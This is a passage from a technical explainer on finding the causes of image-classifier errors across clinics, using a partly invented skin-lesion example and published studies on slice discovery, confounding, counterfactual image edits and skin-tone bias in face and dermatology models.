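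In a second experiment, they left the labels alone and covered 30% of the images in certain classes with random pixel noise. These images made up about 12% of the training set and would have looked suspicious to anyone inspecting the data. But the tracing method flagged few of them, and retraining without them corrected few of the failures. When the researchers instead altered the images to mislead a classifier, removing the altered images helped considerably. A visible defect in the training data may therefore not be the cause of a model's errors, even if both occur in the same classes.

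This method works at clinic B only if the failures are labelled correctly. If staff recorded a benign lesion as malignant and the model correctly called it benign, the update would teach the model the wrong answer. Correctly labelled benign lesions from clinic A would then get the highest scores, and the hospital would delete good data and train the model to repeat the staff's mistake. The hospital should trace only failures that the panel has confirmed, and set some of them aside to test the repair.

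## Where do the errors concentrate, and what does that prove?

Relabelling and retraining are expensive, so it helps to find out first which photographs the model gets wrong. A slice is a subset of the data with a shared property, such as dim lighting. If the label and prediction disagree much more often in one slice than in the rest, that property, or something that often accompanies it, probably contributes to the disagreement. The coarsest slices are the domains, such as clinic A and clinic B.

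### Overfitting or a mismatch between the clinics?

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a cat detector trained largely on internet pictures and then used on pictures from a phone app. A high error rate on the phone pictures may mean that the model never learned the task, that it overfitted (learned its training pictures too closely), or that phone pictures differ from internet ones. Comparing the training error with the phone error can't distinguish the last two causes, because the phone pictures are both new to the model and from a different source.

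Ng's solution is to keep some pictures from the training source out of training, as a "training dev set". The rise in error from the training set to this set measures overfitting. The further rise on the new source measures the mismatch between sources. Ng gives these examples, for a task on which people make almost no mistakes:

| Error on training images | Held-out images, same source | New source | Main problem |
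|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | Overfitting |
| 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Mismatch |
| 10% | 11% | 12% | The model has not learned the task well |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | The model has not learned the task well, and there is a mismatch |

For the skin-lesion classifier, clinic A's test set already separates overfitting from mismatch. Suppose the model's predictions differ from 7% of its training labels. Overfitting then explains the rise to 10% on A's test images, and mismatch explains the further rise to 20% at clinic B.

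Ng arranges such figures in a table with a column for each source and a row for each kind of error. Here is an invented version for the two clinics, where an error is any disagreement with the recorded label:

| Kind of error | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Human: a doctor who sees only the photograph | 6% | 14% |
| Model, on images it trained on | 7% | 12% |
| Model, on images it did not train on | 10% | 20% |

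Ng treats the top two entries in the second column as optional. To get the 12%, the hospital would train a copy of the model with some of clinic B's photographs included, then measure the copy's error on those photographs. The result is informative only if training stops before the copy memorises the labels.

The human entry is more useful here because the doctor never trained on clinic A's photographs. The doctor's error is still eight points higher at clinic B than at clinic A, almost as large an increase as the model's. Clinic B's photographs may be harder to read, or its labels may be less reliable. In either case, training on more photographs like clinic B's may not close the whole gap.

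Ng's "mismatch" includes every difference between the two sources, and the calculation treats the labels as correct, so it would also count wrong labels at clinic B as mismatch. Ng does distinguish inconsistent data from data that are merely different. In his example, a house of a given size costs far more in New York than in Detroit, so adding Detroit prices to the training data makes a model of New York prices worse. Two clinics that label the same lesion differently pose the same problem, and pooling their photographs would not help.

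Ng recommends going through about 100 errors by hand to find out what the mismatch consists of. In one example, a speech recogniser does badly because most of the new recordings come from inside cars. If the training source also includes some car recordings, engineers can check the model's performance on those separately. If it does well on the car recordings it trained on and badly on the held-out ones, more car recordings would probably help. The hospital could run the same check on the few dim photographs from clinic A.

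### Error rates with intervals

The properties used to group images may come from patient records (age, body site), from the image file (camera, exposure time) or from people who inspect the photographs. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends choosing the groups in advance, reporting each estimate with an uncertainty interval, and preferably measuring skin tone rather than judging it. The usual scale, Fitzpatrick skin type, was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and the review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned its validity and repeatability. If staff put many patients in the wrong group, the measured difference between groups will usually be too small.

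Suppose that half of clinic B's 1,000 test photographs show lighter skin and half show darker skin. The label and prediction disagree on 75 of the first 500 (15%) and 125 of the second (25%). For a rate p measured on n images, the 95% Wilson interval, which works reasonably well even for small slices, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 12–18% for lighter skin and 21–29% for darker skin. To test the difference, the hospital divides it by its standard error, using the overall rate of 20%:

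0.10 / √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.95

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 times. The calculation assumes one photograph per patient. If there are several photographs of the same lesion, the classifier tends to be right or wrong on them together, which makes the interval too narrow.

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of slices tested. Someone who tests 20 unrelated slices at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference when there are none. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 must be significant at the 0.25% level, which the difference between skin tones easily is.

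Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used this correction when they compared each slice of a chest X-ray dataset with all the remaining images. They used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for a much larger set of tests, which checked which patient and image properties were unusually common in each slice. This procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and accepts the first k results. About 5% of the accepted results may then be false, whereas Bonferroni is designed to avoid even one. They also defined their slices on one set of images and measured performance on another, so that chance clusters of errors would not count as findings.

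### Comparing confusion matrices between slices

A slice may have a higher error rate only because it contains more cases of a difficult class. It is therefore better to compare the rows of the confusion matrices than the totals. Here are invented disagreements at clinic B, divided by lighting:

| Photographs | Recorded malignant, predicted benign | Recorded benign, predicted malignant |
|---|---|---|
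| Bright | 10 of 300 (3%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |
| Dim | 90 of 200 (45%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| All | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

In the combined matrix, disagreements were equally common in both directions. In the slice of dim photographs, most of the extra disagreements involved lesions recorded as malignant that the model classified as benign. Dim light may make signs of cancer harder for the model to detect. Staff may also be cautious with unclear photographs and record too many harmless lesions as malignant.

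The model's decision threshold can also contribute to such differences. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density in mammograms, simulated label errors in one group of patients. The groups' results depended notably on whether the researchers chose the threshold using correctly labelled validation images.

### Darker skin or dimmer light?

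The ten-point difference between skin tones seems to suggest that clinic A's training set had too few patients with darker skin. Dividing the same 200 disagreements by lighting as well gives a different picture:

| Lighting | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 40 of 400 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Dim | 35 of 100 (35%) | 105 of 300 (35%) |
| All | 75 of 500 (15%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

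Within each lighting level, the rates are the same for both skin tones. The totals differ because 60% of the photographs of darker skin are dim, compared with 20% of those of lighter skin:

lighter skin: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%

darker skin: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 35% = 25%

If 40% of the photographs in each group were dim, both groups would have an error rate of 20%. Lighting is a confounder because it affects the error rate and is unevenly distributed between the groups. The significance test did not reveal this because it only measures whether chance could explain the difference.

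The difference still matters because patients with darker skin receive more doubtful results, whatever the reason. But better lamps would now be a more promising fix than a larger share of darker skin in the training set. The table doesn't completely rule out an effect of skin tone. With this many photographs, the data are also compatible with a skin-tone difference of up to about five points in either direction, the same at both lighting levels.

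The comparison also depends on how the hospital measures lighting. If it calls a photograph dim whenever the average pixel is dark, photographs of darker skin will more often be labeled dim, and the comparison may hide a real effect of skin tone. A record of the lamp and exposure would be safer. Even then, an apparent effect of dim lighting may come from something else, such as the phone that took most of the dim pictures. Published figures may have a similar problem. The gaps that *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports for darker skin and for smartphone settings would overlap if phone pictures were more common for patients with darker skin.

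*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found a real case of confounding in chest X-rays. Classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, had performed differently on men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. The classifiers had learned to treat a visible chest drain, the usual treatment, as a sign of the disease. In one dataset, drains appeared in 23.0% of X-rays of men without pneumothorax but only 14.7% of those of women without it. When the researchers gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the drains explain most of the difference, though the men and women may also have differed in their other illnesses.

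### Do dim photographs mislead the model or the staff?

Even if lighting fully explains the pattern at clinic B, the 35% could come from wrong predictions, wrong labels or both, because it measures how often the model's predictions disagree with the recorded labels. The same is true of the 20% for the whole clinic.

Poor light could affect the staff's labelling too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a measurement whose errors depend on the item, the annotator and the circumstances. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which concerns models that outline objects in images, warns that disagreement underestimates severe label bias when the model has learned the wrong labels. Clinic B's bright photographs could therefore contain more label errors than their 10% disagreement suggests.

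To separate the possibilities, the hospital has to divide its audit by lighting too. In the invented audit described earlier, the panel found the label wrong in 40 of 100 disagreements and the model wrong in 60. Suppose that 30 of the 100 were bright and 70 dim, and that the label was wrong in 12 of the bright ones and 28 of the dim ones. Scaled up to the 60 bright and 140 dim disagreements, this gives:

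| Lighting | Photographs | Only the label wrong | Only the model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 600 | 24 (4%) | 36 (6%) |
| Dim | 400 | 56 (14%) | 84 (21%) |

In this case, both staff and the model make more errors on dim photographs. The audit also found an estimated 16 photographs on which the label and the model were both wrong. If all of these were dim, the two rates for dim photographs would rise to 18% and 25%.

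Slicing compares existing photographs, which may differ in ways other than lighting. Changing the brightness of the same photograph would test lighting's effect on the model more directly. There are also formal methods for estimating how much each cause contributes to a drop in performance from one site to another, such as the one proposed in *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023).

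### Finding slices when no properties are recorded

Often nobody has recorded the lighting or skin tone. Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar images with many errors and leave people to work out what the images have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a well-known method with three steps:

1. **Embed.** A network such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers z, its embedding. Images with similar content get similar numbers.
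2. **Slice.** A clustering procedure groups images that have similar embeddings and also similar labels and predictions.
3. **Describe.** The method compares the average embedding of each slice with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the phrase that fits best.

The clustering step searches for slices S that maximise

Σ_images log Σ_slices P(S) · P(z | S) · [P(Ỹ | S) · P(Ŷ | S)]^γ

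The factor P(z | S) is larger when the images in a slice look alike. The factor in square brackets is larger when most of them have the same label and the same prediction, such as "recorded malignant, predicted benign". A larger γ gives more weight to the type of error and less to appearance.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation the model relied on, and some had an unusually high share of wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, its first phrase correctly described 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlation slices and 39% of those with wrong labels. Clinic B might learn from such a phrase that its errors are in dim photographs, but not which of the three causes is responsible. For the correlation slices in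 everyday photographs, dividing the images into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's clustering.

Some methods assume the cause of errors from the start. Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, asked ChatGPT for unusual backgrounds for each kind of object, then had CLIP choose the one that best fitted each misclassified image. They acknowledge that wrong labels can also cause failures, but CLIP had to choose a background for every failure, so the method would attribute even a mislabelled image's error to its background.

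### Do people draw the right conclusions from slices?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices lead people to correct hypotheses. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 everyday photographs in which a model had often missed an object. The groups came from Domino, from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

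| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. For the two tools, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same rate as for all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the tools select errors. A slice can contain 20 failures with broccoli on pizza even if the model recognises most broccoli on pizza. Three students saw each slice, and for 75% of the slices at least one described a different group from the others.

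The students were not experts in the subject of the images, and the tools are now older, but the researchers' check is still sensible. If a slice suggests that the model fails on dim photographs, the hospital should collect dim photographs regardless of whether the model classified them correctly, and measure the error rate on them.

### Newer tools and tests

Accuracy tends to vary more across discovered slices than across groups defined by recorded properties. Bissoto and colleagues clustered 22,281 test X-rays by their CLIP embeddings and by the predictions of a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 slices they found, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded properties such as age or the direction of the X-ray.

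The group with 61% accuracy is less informative than it looks. The model found 98% of the enlarged hearts in that group but correctly identified only 2% of the normal ones, so it must have predicted "enlarged" for almost every image. Accuracy in the group is therefore nearly the same as precision, and 61% is close to the roughly 58% precision that the published figures imply for the whole test set. Because the clustering was based partly on predictions, the group may be little more than the images the model labeled "enlarged", which form one column of the confusion matrix. Other groups suggest a more specific problem. In one, which consists largely of men with a high body mass index, the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

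The groups also depend on the embedding. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the differences in performance were about as large, but the groups were more closely associated with lung disease and age. The recorded properties did not explain some groups. They point out that the associations they did find do not establish causes.

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted three causes of error in chest X-ray classifiers and searched for them with a version of Domino. They tried seven kinds of input, made up of images, written reports and recorded properties. The table shows how often the planted property occurred among all misclassified images and among the top ten images of the best slice.

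| Planted cause | All errors | Best slice, images only | Best slice, best kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on tubes and other devices | 47% | 57% | 64% |
| Few positive side views in training | 30% | 62% | 91% |
| Wrong training labels on 30% of positive frontal views | 67% | 67% | 74% |

Wrong labels were the hardest cause to locate, partly because the noise also caused errors on images outside the planted group. With images alone, the best slice was no better than a random selection of errors, and only three of the seven kinds of input improved on that. The test sets had only 300 images, and results improved when more of them belonged to the affected group. "Portable" was the word that best distinguished the slices, because X-rays from portable machines are usually frontal views, and a reader who didn't know the planted cause might have blamed the machines.

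*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect slices more closely to how the model reaches its answer. It works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people can understand, such as "asymmetry", and then use only those to predict the class. The method switches each concept on and off to see how much the predicted class changes, keeps the most influential concepts, and clusters the misclassified images by the model's scores for those concepts.

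This separates two kinds of failure. In one slice of bird photographs, the model got a concept wrong. It judged land birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. In other slices, the model got all the key concepts right but the class wrong, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. A group of mislabelled images would produce the second pattern too, so the hospital should check the labels before collecting more cases with rare combinations.

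Researchers tested CB-SLICE and Domino on four datasets with known weak slices, using models whose two stages were trained together. In CB-SLICE's matching slices, 83–100% of the top ten images belonged to the right group, compared with 41–86% for Domino. CB-SLICE had an advantage because its concept lists included the properties that defined the known slices, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance. Konforti and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when concept labels are noisy or incomplete.

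Tests of these tools have two further weaknesses. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), existing benchmarks mainly cover simplified correlations, such as water birds that usually appear in front of water. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds, the dataset with those birds, contains mislabelled images. Some of the apparent model errors on it may therefore be correct predictions.

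### Looking at the most confident errors

Errors that the model makes with high confidence are especially dangerous, because nobody has a reason to check them. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) introduces SF-Visuals, a tool for investigating such errors. It reduces the classifier's internal representation of each image to a point in three dimensions, so that images with similar representations lie close together. Users can colour the points by class, hospital or type of error and click on one to see the image. The tool also shows typical images from each group and lists the errors in order of confidence.

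On skin images, the confident errors seemed to have several sources:

- **Another hospital.** Some malignant lesions from a hospital left out of training were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, and lay deep among the benign ones. The researchers call this an acquisition shift, but the size and shape of the lesions suggest that the patients or cases may have differed too.
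- **Brightness.** When the researchers artificially brightened a photograph of a malignant lesion, the skin looked smoother and the lesion took on a benign appearance.
- **Unfamiliar types of lesion.** Benign lesions of a type left out of training had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions the model knew.
- **A possible labelling error.** One misclassified image from the familiar hospitals lay deep in the benign group. Bungert and colleagues suggest that it was either a rare type of lesion or wrongly labelled, and did not settle which.

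They also measured the effect of these changes by averaging the error rate over different levels of strictness, from keeping every prediction to keeping only the most confident ones. With the simplest confidence score, the average error was 0.5% on familiar skin images, 0.8% on images from other hospitals and 49% on unfamiliar types of lesion. On chest X-rays, it rose from 15% to 23% when the images came from another source. These X-rays were visibly blurrier, but the researchers struggled to relate the errors to particular diseases without a clinical expert.

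## Is lighting, pigmentation or the camera the cause?

In the invented data for clinic B, the label and prediction disagree on 35% of the dim photographs and 10% of the bright ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. Dim light may not be the cause, since the dim and bright photographs may also differ in their phones or patients. A sensitivity test rules out such differences by comparing the model's predictions for each photograph and an altered copy. The patient, lesion and phone are the same in both, so if the prediction changes, the alteration caused it.

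### Darkening the bright photographs

The hospital takes clinic B's 600 bright photographs, makes a copy of each that is as dark as the dim ones, and runs the classifier on both versions. Here are invented results, where "right" means that the prediction matches the recorded label:

| Original photograph | Darkened copy right | Darkened copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 408 | 132 | 540 |
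| Wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 420 | 180 | 600 |

The error rate rises from 10% to 30%. To check whether chance could explain the rise, McNemar's test uses only the 144 photographs on which the model changed from right to wrong (b = 132) or from wrong to right (c = 12). If darkening had no overall effect on accuracy, about half of the changes would go each way. The test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

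χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 120²/144 = 100

Without a real effect, this value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The 95% interval for the rise is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 20 ± 3.6 percentage points

Comparing copies of the same photographs makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose an edit to 600 photographs turned 18 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, raising the errors from 60 to 72. If the two error counts came from separate sets of 600 photographs, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 27% of the time. For paired photographs, the probability is 2% under an exact version of McNemar's test.

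It is best to report both how many answers got worse and how many got better, because the error rate can stay the same while many answers change. If 60 answers got worse and 60 got better, the error rate would still be 10%, but one patient in five would get a different answer depending on the light.

The staff labelled the photographs before anyone darkened them, so the edit can't affect the labels. Wrong labels do shrink the measured effect, because a mislabelled image counts in the wrong direction. If a fraction a of the labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to how the model reacts to the edit, the measured effect is 1 − 2a times the real one. In the audit, about 4% of the labels on bright photographs were wrong, so a measured rise of 20 points means a real one of about 22.

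### The dose-response curve

Repeating the test at several strengths gives a dose-response curve. These figures are also invented:

| Light remaining | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% (file only saved again) | 10% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 40% (typical of clinic B's dim photographs) | 30% |
| 20% | 44% |

The first row is a control for the software, and it shows that saving the file again did not raise the error rate. A moderate loss of light has little effect on the model's accuracy, but further darkening reduces it quickly, so lamps that restored even 60% of the light would prevent most of the errors caused by darkness.

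The hospital can compare this curve with the classifier's error rates on real photographs grouped by brightness. If the error rate on real photographs is already high at 80% of the light, something else that accompanies dim light is probably causing errors.

Each class should also have its own curve. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes an analysis of a 2019 skin-image competition in which image defects affected some diagnoses differently from others.

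### Twenty of the twenty-five points

Darkening reproduces 20 of the 25 points by which the error rate of dim photographs exceeds that of bright ones. The remaining five points could be chance, since their 95% interval runs from −1 to 11. If they are real, they could have several causes:

- Staff may label dim photographs less accurately.
- The phone may add blur, grain or a colour cast.
- The lesions in the dim photographs may be harder to classify.
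- The edit may be milder than real dim light.

Separating the classes helps narrow down the cause. Suppose the model disagrees with the label on 35% of the darkened photographs of lesions recorded as malignant and 25% of those recorded as benign. In the real dim photographs, these rates were 45% and 25%. The 10-point difference is entirely in lesions recorded as malignant, which would fit overcautious labelling by staff.

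The darkened copies may exaggerate the effect of light, so they don't show that light accounts for 80% of the gap and everything else for 20%. They raised the model's errors by about 22 points. In the earlier audit, the model's own errors rose by only 15 to 19 points, from 6% on bright photographs to between 21% and 25% on dim ones, and wrong labels made up most of the rest of the gap. The difference may be chance, because the audit's figures come from only 100 disagreements, but the edit may also be harsher than real dim light.

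### When an edit is invalid

Darkening a photograph realistically is hard. The pixel values in an ordinary image file are not proportional to the amount of light, so halving them corresponds to cutting the light to about a fifth. Darkening a sharp photograph also doesn't reproduce the blur that a phone's longer exposure can cause in a dim room, or the grain that appears when the phone amplifies the signal instead.

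An edit can also remove the information anyone would need to classify the lesion, for example by darkening it into a uniform black patch. The model's failure then shows only that the information is gone. A panel of experts should therefore classify a sample of the edited photographs. If the experts still recognise the lesions and the model doesn't, training on dim images may help, but if the experts can't recognise them either, the clinic needs better photographs.

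Changing skin tone is riskier than changing brightness. An edit that darkens the skin but not the lesion creates a contrast that may never occur in a real patient. Image generators can make more natural changes, but *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that they sometimes produce skin images that are unreliable for diagnosis.

Researchers can test an editing method on classifiers whose behaviour they already know. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes an audit that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to change medically meaningful features of a lesion. As positive controls, the researchers trained classifiers to detect a single feature, which a sound audit should identify. As a negative control, they trained one on shuffled labels. They set each rule for judging the results before the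 run that tested it, and report one that failed.

Clinic B could do the same for lighting by training one classifier on photographs in which all the malignant lesions are dim, so that darkness indicates malignancy, and another on shuffled labels. Darkening the test photographs should make the first classifier more likely to predict "malignant" and have no consistent effect on the accuracy of the second.

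### Do artificial edits predict real failures?

Tests of this kind became common after Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019. It applies 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, to ordinary photographs, each at five strengths. Researchers can use it to compare models, but it was not designed to imitate a particular clinic or camera.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene on the same 15 corruptions and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Models that performed well on the artificial corruptions on average also tended to perform well in the real conditions (correlation 0.76). For single conditions, the correlation was 0.87 for snow and 0.35 for fog. It was only 0.27 between artificial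 brightness and real night, perhaps partly because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

A high correlation means that models rank similarly on the two tests, but accuracy may still fall by different amounts, and a hospital with one classifier needs to know the size of the fall. A rough comparison is possible using experiments on medical images by Bungert and colleagues, who applied changes in brightness, blur, distortion and noise, and separately tested the classifiers on images from a source left out of training. As before, the error rates are averages over different levels of strictness.

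| Images | Familiar source | Artificial corruptions | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 15% | 19% | 23% |
| Cells under a microscope | 13% | 56% | 32% |

On X-rays, the corruptions did less harm than a new source, but on microscope images they did far more. The researchers had not matched the corruptions to the differences between the sources, so an edit based on measurements of clinic B's photographs should imitate the effect of a new source more closely. The hospital should still confirm the result with real photographs.

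### Correcting the dim photographs or taking new ones

The reverse test is to brighten clinic B's 400 dim photographs and check whether the errors disappear. Suppose the error rate falls from 35% to 25%. The audit found that 14% to 18% of the labels on these photographs are wrong, so even a perfect model would be scored wrong on that many. Brightening has therefore removed about half of the errors it could have.

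If brightening the dark photographs doesn't reduce the errors, lighting could still be the cause, because brightening also amplifies grain and can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. A successful correction is more useful because the clinic can apply it to future photographs, provided that it doesn't degrade the bright ones.

Taking new photographs avoids doubts about editing and can separate the lighting from the camera. Staff photograph each lesion four times during one visit, in random order, using two kinds of lighting and two devices. Here are invented error rates for 200 lesions, measured against reference labels:

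| Lighting | Clinic B's phone | Clinic A's camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room light | 24% | 21% |
| Standard lamp | 9% | 7% |

The lamp reduces the error rate by 14 or 15 points with either device, while the better camera reduces it by only two or three. In the first row, the better camera might have corrected 13 wrong answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. That gives a McNemar value of 36/20 = 1.8, so the camera's benefit could be chance. The lamp's effect is smaller than the 22 points estimated from the darkened copies, which suggests that the edit was harsher than clinic B's real conditions.

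Staff can't change a patient's skin tone, but they can compare how much the lamp reduces errors for patients with lighter and darker skin. If it reduces them more for patients with darker skin, lighting and skin tone interact, and neither has a fixed share of the errors.

### Changing the skin tone of faces

The best-known attempts to isolate the effect of skin tone concern programs that classify faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

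The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still 24% to 36%, and the programs made no mistakes on lighter-skinned women. The South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could be as high as 12%, but this is still much lower than the rates for darker-skinned women.

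Differences in image quality between countries therefore can't explain the whole gap. But the comparison doesn't show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tried to change skin tone alone. They ran the August 2018 version of IBM's program on a similar set of 1,204 portraits. It correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and 98.5% of the light-skinned women. Skin tones in the portraits differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, so the researchers altered only brightness. One method shifted all the brightness values by the same amount, while a more realistic one adjusted their distribution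 to match another skin tone.

Lightening the portraits of the 212 dark-skinned women corrected the program's answer for 5 of them with the simple method and 9 with the realistic one. Darkening the portraits of 296 light-skinned women introduced no errors with the simple method and 2 with the realistic one. The researchers conclude that skin tone by itself has minimal effect.

"Minimal" may be slightly too strong. Lightening corrected nine errors, roughly a quarter of those on dark-skinned women, which accounts for about four points of the 16-point gap. But Muthukumar and colleagues don't report how many correct answers lightening made wrong, so the net effect may be smaller, and readers can't apply McNemar's test. The simple method also resembles a change in exposure, so it tests lighting as much as skin tone.

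The researchers then noticed that most of the misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair. The program's accuracy differed by hair length in both groups:

| Women's hair | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

In these portraits, 72% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women. Hair length explains part of the gap, but the gap is still 15 points among women with short hair. The researchers also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, and a gap of 14 to 20 points in favor of light-skinned women remained. They conclude that hair length is not the cause. The cropped-face experiment shows that a gap can arise without hair, but IBM's program received images that included hair and may have used it.

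### Matched artificial faces

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight versions of a face, varying skin tone (light or dark), hair length (shorter or longer) and gender (man or woman) at once. The generator didn't always produce what they requested, so people rated every image for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and realism.

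The researchers removed unclear or unrealistic images, then tested two classifiers they had trained themselves. For each, they fitted a logistic regression to the errors:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ

Here p is the probability of an error, each xⱼ is 1 if the face has property j and 0 otherwise, and βⱼ estimates that property's effect when the others stay the same.

On real portraits like those in *Gender Shades*, both classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women. On the matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, but gender, facial hair, makeup, hair length and age all affected them. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair. Short hair was more common among dark-skinned women in the real portraits, so errors due to hair length appeared to be due to skin tone.

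The two methods suggest different repairs. Results on the real portraits suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training set, while results on the matched faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone, as well as more children.

Both experiments found that skin tone had little effect, but their results for hair length differ. They tested different classifiers, so both results could be right. In the artificial faces, lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may have hidden an effect of hair length on men. Changing a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that earrings may have made dark-skinned women easier to classify, and this could have hidden an effect of skin tone.

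*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later extended the method to face recognition, where a program decides whether two pictures show the same person. The researchers made 48,000 pairs of artificial faces and collected 555,000 human judgements to establish what the pictures showed.

*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) examined the brightness of skin in real photographs. Programs wrongly matched different people more often when both photographs were very dark or very bright than when both had medium brightness. Photographs of African Americans were darker on average than those of Caucasians. The researchers suggest adjusting the lighting for each person until their skin is within a target brightness range.

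More recent evidence suggests that results on artificial faces may not hold for real ones. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested programs that predict which images people will prefer. The researchers changed skin lightness pixel by pixel in both generated faces and real photographs. The measured preference between lighter and darker skin was −0.211 on generated faces but only +0.032, in the opposite direction, on real ones. They attribute the large effect to how the generator renders faces. Rendering could also hide a real effect, so the matched-face result needs confirmation on real photographs too.

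### Skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed labels

The true class is harder to establish for a skin lesion than for a face. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) used 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied. The researchers matched patients with the darkest skin (Fitzpatrick types V–VI) to patients with the lightest (types I–II) by diagnosis where possible, and by age, sex and date. Staff typically took the photographs with clinic phones from about six inches away, and three dermatologists found no significant difference in quality between the two groups' photographs.

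The researchers tested three classifiers, plus the majority vote of the three dermatologists, who saw only the photographs.

| | AUROC, lighter / darker | Malignant lesions found (sensitivity), lighter / darker | Benign lesions cleared (specificity), lighter / darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 41% / 12% | 75% / 89% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 69% / 23% | 38% / 68% |
| HAM 10000 model | 0.72 / 0.57 | 2% / 6% | 99% / 99% |
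| Dermatologists | 0.75 / 0.62 | 84% / 40% | 60% / 79% |

(The paper's running text gives the dermatologists' sensitivity as 72% and 59%, but the p-value it reports fits the figures in its table, which are used here.)

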